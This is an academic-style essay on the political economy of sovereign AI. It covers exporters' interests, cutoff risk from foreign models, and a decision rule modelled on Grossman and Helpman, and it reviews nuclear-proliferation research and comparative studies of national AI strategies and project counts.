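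Farrell and Newman illustrate the difference with banking and the internet. The United States, working with European allies, could both read and block traffic on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet it could spy on an enormous scale, but it had no legal way to order American internet companies to cut a country off. The number of sellers is another limit. The oil market has so many that no state can close it.

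AI's obvious hubs are the chipmakers, the big cloud companies and a few model developers, but it remained uncertain whether American law would let the government use the models as a chokepoint. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the use of export-control law plausible but calls the facts murky. The legal power that Farrell and Newman found missing for the internet in 2019 appears to exist for AI. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares this power with China's hold over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz.

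The June order may not have been coercion. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, whereas Leicht believes that Washington acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and barely considered its allies. For exporters, an accidental cutoff may be more worrying than a deliberate one. A government can avoid punishment by doing what the other side wants, but such restraint offers no protection against a supplier that isn't considering its customers.

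Access can also serve as a reward. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites a report that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told the Japanese government on a visit that selected Japanese banks would get Anthropic's Mythos model. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* expects broad access to ordinary models and increasingly selective access to the best ones, on terms that vary by country. If that happens, cutoff risk will include being kept a version behind a competitor, which would do less damage than a full suspension but could last much longer.

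Farrell and Newman discuss domestic politics only briefly, but their argument closely fits Solingen's theory. They argue that a state's ability to resist depends partly on its independence from economic interests that want to keep the benefits of the network. Firms that have built their business on American models are such an interest. They will want to stay in the network as long as the benefits exceed the risk, and a government that depends on them will find it hard to leave. This calculation can change. For example, after ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm, was excluded from American supply chains, China's leaders began a major review of their reliance on foreign chips.

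### Techno-blocs and the firms inside them

Weymouth looks at the same dependence from the companies' side. A few of them control the chips, computing power and models that everyone else needs, and decide who gets access and on what terms. He calls them "digital warlords" because governments can bargain with them but cannot fully control them. Nvidia, for example, supplies 92% of the graphics processors in data centres and owns the programming interface that most AI developers use.

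Governments respond by trying to regain authority over this infrastructure. They can act alone, with export controls or bans on foreign platforms, but few have enough chips, energy, talent and money to do so. Many therefore form what Weymouth calls techno-blocs, alliances of states and AI companies that share resources among members and keep others out. The United Arab Emirates accepted American security standards and offered money and cheap energy in return for Nvidia's chips. Germany is working with OpenAI to develop AI for public services, which runs in the cloud of the German company SAP. A state may belong to several blocs at once.

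Weymouth argues that the largest and most productive multinationals used to lobby for open markets because their supply chains crossed borders. The leading AI companies, he claims, increasingly ally with governments instead, sometimes for protectionist ends. If he is right, the outward-looking coalition is losing some of the members it needs most. His evidence is mainly published deals, which show what firms accepted but reveal much less about what they lobbied for. A company may sign a sovereignty deal with one government while asking another to keep its market open.

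Membership in a bloc may also weaken a government's case for building its own model by making a cutoff from foreign models less likely. But membership gives the leading state more ways to punish a member that tries to become independent, so exporters in a bloc may be both safer from a cutoff and more cautious about supporting independence.

### A decision rule

The economists Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, offer a model that combines these competing considerations. They treat trade policy as something that a government sells. Each organised industry offers the government larger political contributions for policies it likes better, and the government chooses the policy that maximises a weighted sum of contributions and the welfare of voters in general. Grossman and Helpman (2000), in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, summarise the result for tariffs. Organised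 industries get more protection if their output is large relative to imports and if imports would fall little when prices rose.

A simpler rule in the same spirit fits the choice between pursuit and restraint. Give each domestic group *i* a net gain *g* from pursuit, in money, and a political weight *w*. The government pursues if

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ > 0.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, instead model a single planner who divides a budget among data, computing power, AI models and local norms, and chooses how open to be to the rest of the world. The planner puts a fixed weight on sovereignty relative to openness. A government that already knows what it wants could use the model to plan, but the model leaves out the groups that would push that weight up or down, so it cannot explain why two similar countries want different things.

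For exporters, the net gain from pursuit is

g = q·e·L − p·R − t.

Here *q* is the risk of a cutoff over the life of the programme, *L* is what exporters would lose in a cutoff, and *e* is the share of that loss that a domestic model would cover. The risk of retaliation is *p*, the cost of retaliation to exporters is *R*, and their share of the taxes that pay for the programme is *t*. The term *q·e·L* is the insurance value of a domestic model, and the other two terms are the cost of that insurance.

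In the nuclear case, the insurance was worth almost nothing to exporters and the expected loss from retaliation (*p·R*) was large, so they had strong reason to object. They may have less reason to object in the AI case, because the insurance may be valuable and the retaliation may never come.

### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a cutoff would cost a country's exporters $40 billion, and a domestic model would cover half of that loss. Retaliation has a 5% chance of happening and would cost exporters $30 billion, and their share of the taxes is $0.5 billion. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how the outcome then depends on the risk of a cutoff.

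| Cutoff risk (q) | Insurance value (q·e·L) | Expected retaliation (p·R) | Tax (t) | Exporters' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +2.0 |

At a cutoff risk of 2%, exporters lose $1.6 billion from pursuit and should oppose it. They break even at 10% and gain $2 billion at 20%. The exporters sell the same goods to the same customers in every row, so a researcher who classified the country by its trade would put it in the same category throughout.

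The break-even risk is (p·R + t) / (e·L). It falls from 10% to 2.5% if there is no threat of retaliation, because exporters then pay only the tax. If the chance of retaliation rises to 20%, the break-even risk rises to 32.5%. A credible threat of trade retaliation can therefore keep exporters opposed to pursuit even if they think a cutoff is fairly likely.

The quality of the domestic model matters just as much. If it covers a tenth of the loss instead of half, exporters break even only at a cutoff risk of 50%. Leicht thinks models that trail the frontier would do little good in the situation meant to justify them, where the United States withholds the best systems and those systems determine who wins. If the United States doesn't withhold them, Leicht argues, companies can simply import them. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that even a weaker national model is worth having as an "always-on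 fallback" and as a bargaining chip with American suppliers.

The evidence suggests that *e* varies widely by task. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports on tests that the British and American governments ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. In a test of writing software exploits, it achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap. Even so, a model that can complete over half the steps in one task may be no help with a harder one. Leicht's argument is strongest for work where a small lead decides the outcome,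 such as cyber defence, and weakest for routine office work.

Open-weight models also affect *L*. A company that can download Kimi K3 after a cutoff loses less, so a national model helps it only where that model does better than Kimi K3. For many firms this benefit may be small, unless they cannot use Chinese models for legal or security reasons.

The formula also assumes that pursuit leaves cutoff risk unchanged. A national project that needs American chips might provoke Washington into withholding both chips and models. Suppose pursuit raises the risk from 10% to 15%. Exporters' expected loss from a cutoff is then $4 billion without the project and $3 billion with it, so the insurance is worth $1 billion instead of $2 billion. Exporters who would have broken even now lose $1 billion. If a domestic alternative instead makes the supplier more careful and cuts the risk to 5%, those exporters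 gain $1 billion. Which case is more realistic probably depends on how much the project still needs American hardware.

Exporters' opposition alone does not decide the outcome, because the government also weighs the interests of other groups. Suppose AI developers gain $3 billion from the programme, while exporters lose $1.6 billion at a cutoff risk of 2%. Exporters then prevail only if the government gives a dollar of their losses at least 1.875 times as much weight as a dollar of the developers' gains.

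Political donations alone are unlikely to give exporters that advantage. Let *a* be the weight that a government puts on general welfare relative to contributions. In the standard version of Grossman and Helpman's model, a dollar of gain to a group counts for *a* if the group has no lobby and 1 + *a* if it has one. Even against developers with no lobby, exporters get a ratio of 1.875 only if *a* is about 1.14 or lower. *Protection for Sale* (Goldberg and Maggi, 1999) tests the model on American trade barriers in 1983 and finds that welfare weighed many times more than contributions. If *a* were 10, having a lobby would raise a group's weight by only a tenth. One country's trade barriers in one year are weak evidence about AI policy elsewhere, but the result suggests that exporters need other sources of influence, such as the jobs and tax revenue they provide.

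The size of firms probably matters too. In *Firm Heterogeneity and Lobby Participation*, Bombardini changes the model so that each company decides whether to lobby. A large exporter can afford its own lobbyists and will capture much of the benefit, whereas a thousand small exporters with the same total sales may each wait for someone else to act.

Taxpayers and other users of AI also affect the total. Suppose that taxpayers outside the export sector pay $2.5 billion. If all three groups have equal weight, the total is −$1.1 billion and the government holds back. If those taxpayers count for half as much because they are scattered and barely notice the bill, the total is +$0.15 billion and the government goes ahead, even though exporters' interests and weight are unchanged. Governments can also buy off opponents. Leicht sets aside about $80 billion of his project's estimated $500 billion for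 payments he calls bribes, such as energy subsidies and money for regions that host data centres.

### Three ways restraint fails

The rule allows an open economy to pursue frontier AI in three quite different political situations.

Sometimes exporters oppose pursuit because they expect to lose from it, but developers, security agencies or nationalist politicians have more influence. This happened to Germany's exporters before 1914. In the example, it happens at a cutoff risk of 2% if exporters lack the extra political weight.

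Exporters that once stood to lose from their government's pursuit of a national AI model sometimes come to gain from it, because the risk of being cut off from foreign AI has risen, retaliation has become less likely or the domestic model has improved. The outward-looking coalition may be as strong as ever but now favour a national model. This possibility is the most damaging to a simple transfer of Solingen's theory, because greater dependence on foreign technology would make pursuit more likely.

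Sometimes exporters also have little or no reason to object in the first place. Without retaliation, exporters in the example lose $0.1 billion at a cutoff risk of 2%, which is hardly enough to justify campaigning against the programme. They would need 30 times the developers' political weight to stop it. If they also pay no tax towards it, they gain a little at any cutoff risk above zero.

All three end in the same decision, but earlier records can show which one occurred. If exporters were outweighed, their objections should appear in consultation papers, parliamentary testimony or letters from business federations, and the government should have overruled or compensated them. If exporters changed sides, the same firms or associations should have earlier opposed the programme or asked for uninterrupted foreign access, and the change should follow some event that altered the risks. Their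 spending is better evidence than their statements, because a company that now fears a cutoff will pay for a second supplier or move work to a model it can run itself.

Exporters' silence throughout a programme is only weak evidence that they had no reason to object. They may have complained in private, or officials may have designed the programme to avoid complaints, for instance by leaving foreign companies free to bid for public contracts. In the second case exporters did restrain the government, but a researcher who looked only for open conflict would miss it. A trade threat is a better test, because exporters who were silent because they had nothing to fear should start to object once a trading partner threatens tariffs over the programme.

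Comparing exporters also helps test the theory. A furniture maker that sells mainly to the United States and uses little AI has a large *R* and a small *L*. An outsourcing company that runs on American models and serves customers in many countries has a small *R* and a large *L*. After a cutoff, the outsourcing company should move towards supporting a national model, while the furniture maker should hardly move. After an American tariff threat, the furniture maker should be the one to protest. If both shift together after either event, a general cause such as nationalism or government pressure explains this better than the interests in the formula.

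Researchers cannot observe political weights directly, and if they choose the weights after a decision, they can make the rule explain any decision. As with coalition labels, they would have to settle the weights beforehand, estimating them from jobs, tax payments, lobbying budgets or success in earlier disputes.

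## Statistical and survey tests on nuclear weapons

Solingen classified the 98 coalitions in *Mapping Internationalization*, which governed states in the Middle East, North Africa, Asia and southern South America, by who supported them. She identified each leader's supporters from party platforms, memoirs, press reports, parliamentary debates and interviews with politicians, officers and business leaders. She classed a coalition as a hybrid if it mixed the usual supporters of outward-looking and inward-looking governments. A ruler's coalition could change type. Egypt's Anwar Sadat counts as inward-looking until 1973 and outward-looking from 1974, when he opened the economy.

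### What the 98 coalitions did in office

Solingen then compared the policies of the three types.

| Measure | Outward-looking | Hybrid | Inward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, average % of GDP | 88 | 52 | 38 |
| Exports, average % of GDP | 44 | 25 | 16 |
| Military spending, average % of GDP | 4.6 | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| Military spending, average % of government spending | 20 | 22 | 31 |
| International crises started, total | 2 | about 17 | over 30 |

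She used an analysis of variance, which tests whether the differences between groups are larger than chance would produce, given the variation within each group. The differences in trade and military spending were easily large enough. But she counted every year of a coalition as a separate observation, which gave 589 observations for military spending. Budgets change slowly, so thirty years of Suharto's Indonesia provide far less evidence than thirty unrelated cases would. She also merged the 98 coalitions into 55 entries, one of which covers up to 16 Thai governments. The evidence is therefore weaker than the significance tests suggest.

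A few countries account for much of the contrast. Singapore's trade averaged 314% of GDP. Without it, the outward-looking average falls from 88% to about 56%, close to the hybrids' 52%.

The contrast in military spending comes from one region. In the Middle East and North Africa, the figures in Solingen's tables average about 13% of GDP for inward-looking coalitions and 7% for outward-looking ones. Everywhere else, both types averaged just under 4%. Outward-looking coalitions there may still have shown some restraint, since those in South Korea and Taiwan faced much greater dangers than inward-looking ones in Argentina or Brazil.

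Comparisons within a country hold its geography constant, and they support Solingen's argument more often than not. South Korea's military spending fell from 5.5% of GDP to 4.6% after Park turned to exports. Egypt's fell from 52% in 1975 to 13% in 1979, although Egypt also made peace with Israel in those years. Chile's rose from 2.8% under Salvador Allende, whom she classes as inward-looking, to 5.5% under the outward-looking Augusto Pinochet, who nearly went to war with Argentina in 1978.

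Part of the result on military spending also follows from the definitions. If support from generals and arms makers helps to classify a coalition as inward-looking, we would expect such coalitions to spend more on arms. The result for trade has a similar weakness.

Solingen ran no such test of her claim about weapons of mass destruction. She supports it with cases, and the best are probably Argentina and Brazil. Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, both of whom she classes as outward-looking, explicitly renounced nuclear weapons for the first time in their countries' history and accepted mutual inspections.

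Other cases fit less well. South Korea and Taiwan both worked on nuclear weapons under coalitions she classes as outward-looking, Israel kept its nuclear capability under all three types of coalition, and Allende's inward-looking government in Chile never sought a bomb. There could still be a tendency despite these exceptions, but we can't tell from the cases how strong it is.

### Trade, threats and capability

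Other political scientists tested the link between domestic politics and nuclear weapons directly, using far more countries and simpler measures. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) divided the path to a bomb into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country that has not yet reached a stage will reach it in a given year. They also used a multinomial logit model, which estimates which of several categories a country is likely to be in, given factors such as its wealth and its enemies.

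Singh and Way found that countries poorly integrated into the world economy were more likely to move towards a bomb, as one would expect from Solingen's theory. But the level of economic development, external threats and the lack of a great power's protection were also strongly associated with proliferation. The last finding is in tension with Solingen's argument that security guarantees are neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint, but does not contradict it. Smoking, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, yet greatly raises the risk. Solingen's exceptions show that guarantees don't by themselves determine whether a state seeks a bomb, while Singh and Way's result suggests that they make it less likely.

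Integration in the world economy can mean a high level of trade or a rapid rise towards one. A study that measured only the level of trade would have put South Korea in 1963 among the countries most likely to want a bomb.

*Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Jo and Gartzke, 2007) separated the decision to run a weapons programme from the possession of a weapon. Security concerns helped to explain both. Technical capability also helped to explain which states had programmes, while economic capability and domestic politics helped to explain which states ended up with weapons. Capability is an obvious alternative to any political explanation, since a poor country without physicists may lack weapons only because it can't build them.

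*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that a civil nuclear programme provides some of the technical means to build a weapon but also creates political obstacles to building one. South Korea and Taiwan, which imported their power plants, are examples.

### Explaining old cases and predicting new ones

*Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Bell 2016) retested 31 proposed causes of proliferation that earlier studies had considered significant. Only a minority explained the existing pattern of proliferation well, and even fewer improved predictions.

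A model can explain the cases used to build it without being able to predict others. With 31 variables to choose from and perhaps two dozen weapons programmes, a researcher can nearly always find a combination that fits, because some variables will happen to distinguish Libya, Pakistan and South Africa from their neighbours. A harder test, which a model based on coincidences will fail, is to build the model from data on every country except Pakistan and then check whether it predicts Pakistan's weapons programme.

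Bell used three methods. Extreme bounds analysis re-estimates a variable's effect alongside many combinations of other variables to see whether the effect holds. Cross-validation repeats the Pakistan exercise across the data, each time leaving out some cases and predicting them from the rest. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits countries by conditions such as whether they face a rival and whether they are rich. It can find effects that appear only when certain conditions occur together, which an ordinary regression often misses.

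Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, summarise the results as showing that no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation, and that the elaborate models predicted little better than an extremely simple one. Bell did not conclude that the 31 variables have no effect. A cause that works indirectly, or that researchers measure badly, can look weak in a regression.

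Solingen and Malnight base their defence on that last point. They repeat Solingen's warning about the ratio of trade to GDP and add that none of Bell's 31 variables measured the strength of outward-looking coalitions, so in their view Bell's results do not count against the theory.

That is fair, but if trade is a poor measure of coalitions, Singh and Way's finding on integration can't count for much in the theory's favour either. The remaining evidence is Solingen's own classification and her case histories, which readers need not accept as predictions because she knew how the cases had turned out. The labels in *Mapping Internationalization* would allow a better test. A researcher could leave out a whole region, estimate from the others how often each type of coalition sought a bomb, and check the estimate against the omitted region.

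Solingen and Malnight made one forecast, when the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was new. They expected the fate of Iran's programme to depend significantly on the balance between supporters and opponents of economic openness. They did not predict which side would win, and it is hard to see what outcome would have proved them wrong. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions, which took away much of what the supporters of openness had to offer.

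The theory is also more conditional than most statistical models allow. In *Domestic Coalitional Analysis and the Democratic Peace*, Solingen (2001) expects a coalition's effect to depend on its strength at home and on who governs the neighbouring states. A regression that estimates one average effect of openness for every country will miss these conditions. Solingen says it would count heavily against the theory if strong outward-looking coalitions went to war with one another, or if strong inward-looking ones cooperated closely for a long time. For nuclear weapons, the equivalent would be a strong outward-looking coalition that built a bomb while similar coalitions governed its neighbours.

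The causes of proliferation may also change over time. Kaplow points out that most studies treat them as the same in 2010 as in 1945, although nuclear technology has become easier to obtain and the non-proliferation treaty has come into force. He therefore builds models on data from one period and tests them on others. Solingen and Malnight agree that a study should at least separate the years before the treaty from those after it.

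### Why rare events cause trouble

Weapons programmes start so rarely that even a fairly accurate model can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a researcher follows 150 countries for 50 years, or 7,500 country-years, and 15 of the countries start a programme. A model that always predicts "no programme" would be right 99.8% of the time but useless, because it would miss every start. A better model might predict 12 of the 15 starts and raise false alarms in only 5% of the other country-years. That would produce about 374 false alarms, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct.

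With so few programmes, a handful of doubtful cases can decide the result. If 6 of 100 closed-economy states and 3 of 100 open-economy states started programmes, closed states would appear twice as likely to do so. If new evidence removed one closed state from the list and added one open state, the figures would be 5 and 4, and most of the difference would disappear.

Doubtful cases are common because governments hide their weapons programmes. Jo and Gartzke count Egypt as never having had one because it failed to acquire the large reactors needed to make plutonium. Solingen cites Egypt under Nasser as an example of an inward-looking government with nuclear ambitions. Jo and Gartzke also leave out Australia because they regard its part in the British programme of the 1950s as a joint project. For suspect states, they date the start of a programme to the year nuclear activity noticeably increased,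 which is sensible but leaves room for argument.

Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, put this ambiguity first among five serious problems with such studies. They say researchers rarely check whether their findings hold under a different choice of dates. They also say the studies omit prestige and bureaucratic power, and often use poor proxies for the factors they include. Both omitted factors matter in Solingen's account of inward-looking coalitions, so even the better studies may leave out part of what she describes.

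When PNNL, an American government laboratory, built a model of how likely states are to seek nuclear weapons, too few states were at any stage of a programme for its researchers to check the model against current data. They tested it on historical data instead, a method called back-casting. This is a reasonable substitute, but the theories behind the model already drew on that history.

### Which came first, the trade or the restraint

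Even with plenty of accurate data, a link between trade and nuclear restraint would not prove that trade causes restraint. A bomb programme can reduce trade by prompting sanctions, which is why Solingen discarded Iraq's trade figures after 1990. A government that plans to build a bomb may also reduce its dependence on foreign trade beforehand. Or an alliance may cause both trade and restraint, if the protecting power opens its market to an ally and also persuades it not to build a bomb.

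Research on the non-proliferation treaty faces the same difficulty. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 6 of 13 statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship. Countries choose whether to join. Some never wanted a bomb and give up nothing by signing, while others want one but sign under pressure, after which inspections and the threat of sanctions may hold them back. Both kinds appear in the data as members without bombs.

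Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that looked very similar. They put the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical estimate so far, and notes that an unmeasured difference between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse the result. But the comparison could miss a government's wish for a bomb, since governments keep such wishes secret.

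A similar study of trade would compare countries with the same threats, allies, wealth and technical skill but different coalitions. There may be too few such countries, since those as similar as South Korea, Taiwan and Japan also had the same type of coalition.

### What surveys can add

A survey experiment avoids self-selection because researchers randomly assign the information each respondent receives. South Korea is a good place to run one because it is a trading democracy that borders a nuclear-armed enemy, and pollsters there have repeatedly found majority support for developing nuclear weapons. In the simplest design, half the respondents say whether they support South Korea developing its own nuclear weapons. The other half answer the same question after reading that other countries would probably respond with economic sanctions. The difference in support between the two groups estimates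 the effect of the warning.

Suppose 2,000 people take part in a survey, and support is 60% without a warning about sanctions and 50% with it. The margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so the warning clearly matters. Solingen's theory also implies that people who depend on exports should react more strongly than people who don't. If a fifth of the respondents work for exporters, the margin of error on that comparison is about 11 points. A survey large enough to detect the warning's overall effect may therefore be much too small to test whether the effect is stronger among people who depend on exports.

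Wording also matters, because someone who reads about sanctions may worry less about lost exports than about losing American protection, which would support a different theory. Separate groups should therefore read about lost trade, a weakened alliance and the cost to taxpayers. Asking the same people twice, before and after a list of drawbacks, is cheaper but less reliable, since some will give the answer the interviewer seems to want. Such a list also leaves out the replies that supporters of the bomb could make in a real debate.

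Even a large, well-measured fall in support would show only what voters think, whereas Solingen's theory is mostly about organised groups. Park, a military ruler, cancelled South Korea's programme without a public vote. Public opinion matters more in a democracy, but a government may still pay closer attention to a few exporters and generals than to a poll. A survey of business leaders, officials and members of parliament would test the theory more directly, though a representative sample would be harder to get.

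### What carries over to AI

The effect sizes in the nuclear studies can't be applied to AI, where the treaty and most of the penalties are missing. Even models built for nuclear weapons predict new nuclear cases poorly, and AI differs from the cases in their data much more than Pakistan differs from Libya. At most, the studies suggest that where foreign governments punish a programme, states that depend on trade may be more reluctant to start one. They don't show what exporters do when losing access to foreign technology is the greater danger.

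AI programmes should be easier to study than nuclear weapons programmes in some ways. Governments usually announce them and publish at least part of the budget, so researchers should disagree less about whether a programme existed. AI programmes are also more common and vary in scale and progress. A researcher can compare how much governments spend, or how far they have moved from reliance towards pursuit, without waiting for a handful of dramatic events.

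More serious problems are that few governments have a real choice and only a few years of data exist. Many programmes began at about the same time, in response to the same American and Chinese models, and governments copy one another, so forty such programmes provide much less information than forty independent decisions would. Rich countries also tend to trade a lot and can afford to train models, so a simple comparison could easily find that openness is correlated with pursuit even if wealth explains both.

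A model based on coalitions would be useful for AI only if it predicted the choices of countries left out of the analysis better than a model that used just wealth and the size of the domestic technology industry.

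## Comparisons of AI strategies across many countries

Researchers who compare countries on AI have rarely studied governing coalitions. Most have studied what governments write in their strategies, which parts of the supply chain a country controls, or why its leaders want domestic AI. Others count government projects, which is a better measure of how much governments pursue domestic AI but still overstates it.

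### What governments write

Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, compared the latest national AI strategies of 56 countries. They scored each document on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring did not rely on keywords, so two strategies could score alike despite using different vocabulary. They used the scores to measure each strategy's governance orientation, which weighs language about ethics and regulation against language about growth and innovation, and its emphasis on practical delivery. They then sorted the countries into four clusters by their scores on all eight themes.

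Antoine and Chalmers found that countries' AI strategies do not divide into blocs following an American, a European or a Chinese model. Their analysis groups China with India, Japan and Singapore; the United States with Bangladesh, Brazil and Sweden; and South Korea with France, Germany and Saudi Arabia.

The clusters don't follow openness to trade either. Singapore's trade is more than three times its GDP and India's is less than half of its GDP, yet their strategies have similar priorities. The United Arab Emirates is one of the world's two biggest public spenders on domestic AI, but it falls into the same cluster as Jamaica and Malawi, whose strategies engage only lightly with any of the themes, so a researcher who used strategies to measure effort would badly misjudge it. A country's position also depends on which document is analysed. Antoine and Chalmers say that a shorter American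 policy text from March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere on their map.

Earlier work found even less of a pattern. Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* rated 34 strategies as high, medium or low on six attributes, and only three pairs of countries, including Sweden and the United Arab Emirates, had identical profiles. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) compared the aims in 15 to 20 strategies with the instruments meant to achieve them, and found both matches and mismatches.

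### What countries control and what they say they want

*Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026), a summary of a report by Mulani and Joshua Brause, profiles 12 countries and blocs across energy, computing power, chips, data, models and critical minerals. Mulani and Brause assessed each one's control over AI capabilities (autonomy) and its ability to maintain them through a shock (resilience). They class the United States and China as fully sovereign, and South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as partially sovereign. The European Union and Britain are beginning to reduce their dependence, while Israel, Singapore and Australia remain largely dependent.

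This ranking reflects both governments' choices and the assets their countries already have. The Netherlands probably owes its place to ASML, the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. ASML gives the Dutch government bargaining power, but it doesn't train language models, and its market position doesn't show that the government is trying to develop one.

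CSET's framework relates three motives (national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power) to the layers of the AI stack in five countries, using official documents and leaders' statements. The United States and China act mainly out of national interest, France for technological sovereignty, Singapore for soft power, and India for all three reasons. CSET includes protecting domestic industries, trade and labour in the national interest. A protected industry and an exporter may want opposite policies, so grouping them together obscures the conflict that matters most in Solingen's theory.

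In a February 2026 report on middle powers, Chatham House reviewed the AI strategies of 16 countries and the European Union, alongside those of the United States and China. It found that governments wanted domestic AI for security, growth, better public services, geopolitical leverage and the protection of national values. Only the United States and China sought to dominate the frontier. A government can still pursue frontier AI without expecting to lead, by paying for a model near the frontier. South Korea, for example, has announced $75 billion of investment and wants to control the full AI stack.

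Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, offers a competing explanation of why governments act. Wang adapts the historian Charles Tilly's argument that war forced European rulers to build stronger states to propose that rivalry over AI now has a similar effect. The more sharply a country's elites perceive the rivalry, the more they invest in the state's ability to raise resources, give orders, provide services and gather information. Wang finds this pattern in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore.

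The choice of cases weakens the finding. Wang used the method of agreement, which looks for a common cause among cases with the same outcome. All four governments had strengthened their capacity, so the sample excluded any that perceived a sharp rivalry but did little about it. Wang also uses official statements about competition as evidence of both what elites perceive and what the state has built, which makes the two more likely to appear linked. The study shows that governments in very different positions talk about rivalry when they expand their AI programmes, but Wang doesn't compare perceived rivalry with the interests of domestic groups, so the study can't show that rivalry matters more.

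### Counting projects

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. As of June 2026, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists 184 of them. Infrastructure makes up 59%, models 32% and data 9%, with some projects in more than one category. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports projects in 67 countries, up from 16 governments in 2023.

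Part of the recent growth comes from better record-keeping. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by one of the index's creators, reports that the index's first edition, in April 2026, listed 139 projects. The total has since risen by 45, but governments launched only 41 projects in the whole first half of the year, so CNAS must have added some older ones.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) also sets a low bar for counting projects. A project with a public budget needs $2 million of government money if it builds infrastructure and $250,000 if it produces a model or a dataset. CNAS chose low thresholds to avoid mistaking poverty for a lack of ambition. As a result, a $4.2 million grant for computers at the University of Cape Town and a government cloud in Abu Dhabi with a listed budget of $3.54 billion each count as one project. Four in ten of the countries have only one project.

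The CNAS index leaves out contracts for ready-made commercial AI, which are the clearest cases of reliance. It is therefore a poor source on decisions not to build, because a government that considered a national model but chose to buy access instead would not appear in it.

### Why strategies and budgets overstate pursuit

Ministers can use a national AI strategy to announce an ambition and please domestic developers while leaving the funding to a later budget. Stanford HAI, which tracks the adoption of national strategies, warns that these strategies show "policy intent rather than actual progress".

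Budgets are better evidence, but CNAS's totals combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the original documents often don't separate them. Even on this broad measure, ten countries account for about 90% of the disclosed money, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

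A large sum may also cover much more than AI hardware. Abu Dhabi's budget works out at more than $800,000 for each of the somewhat over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in its cloud. France's Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre with 13,800 newer Nvidia chips, or about $60,000 a chip, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The loan may not cover the site's full cost, but the gap is so wide that most of Abu Dhabi's budget probably pays for things other than AI hardware.

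Governments can also spend heavily on AI sovereignty without getting closer to building their own model. In 2024 a Japanese state-backed fund bought JSR, which makes light-sensitive chemicals for chip factories, for $6 billion. Christoph (2026) argues in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* that the purchase added little to the control Japan already had through its export laws. By May 2026 the fund was considering selling JSR.

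Most of the projects are for infrastructure, and 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026 involved it. A data centre can run foreign models as easily as domestic ones. More than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Of the 25 model projects whose starting model is disclosed, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta.

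About 40% of model projects now train a model from scratch, the highest share so far. CNAS judges that all of these models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Size is only a rough guide to quality, but a fortyfold difference suggests that most of these governments aren't trying to catch up.

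Public budgets can also understate a government's pursuit of frontier AI. Mistral financed its data centre with bank loans, and SK Telecom bought its own chips for its entry in South Korea's AI contest. A government that helps a strong private developer through contracts or favourable rules may spend very little and still be pursuing frontier AI.

### Switzerland's Apertus

The Apertus model shows what a serious effort below the frontier can achieve. EPFL and ETH Zurich trained it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on public machines and released it openly on 2 September 2025. According to Christoph, training took more than 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). At an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, that would cost a little over $20 million.

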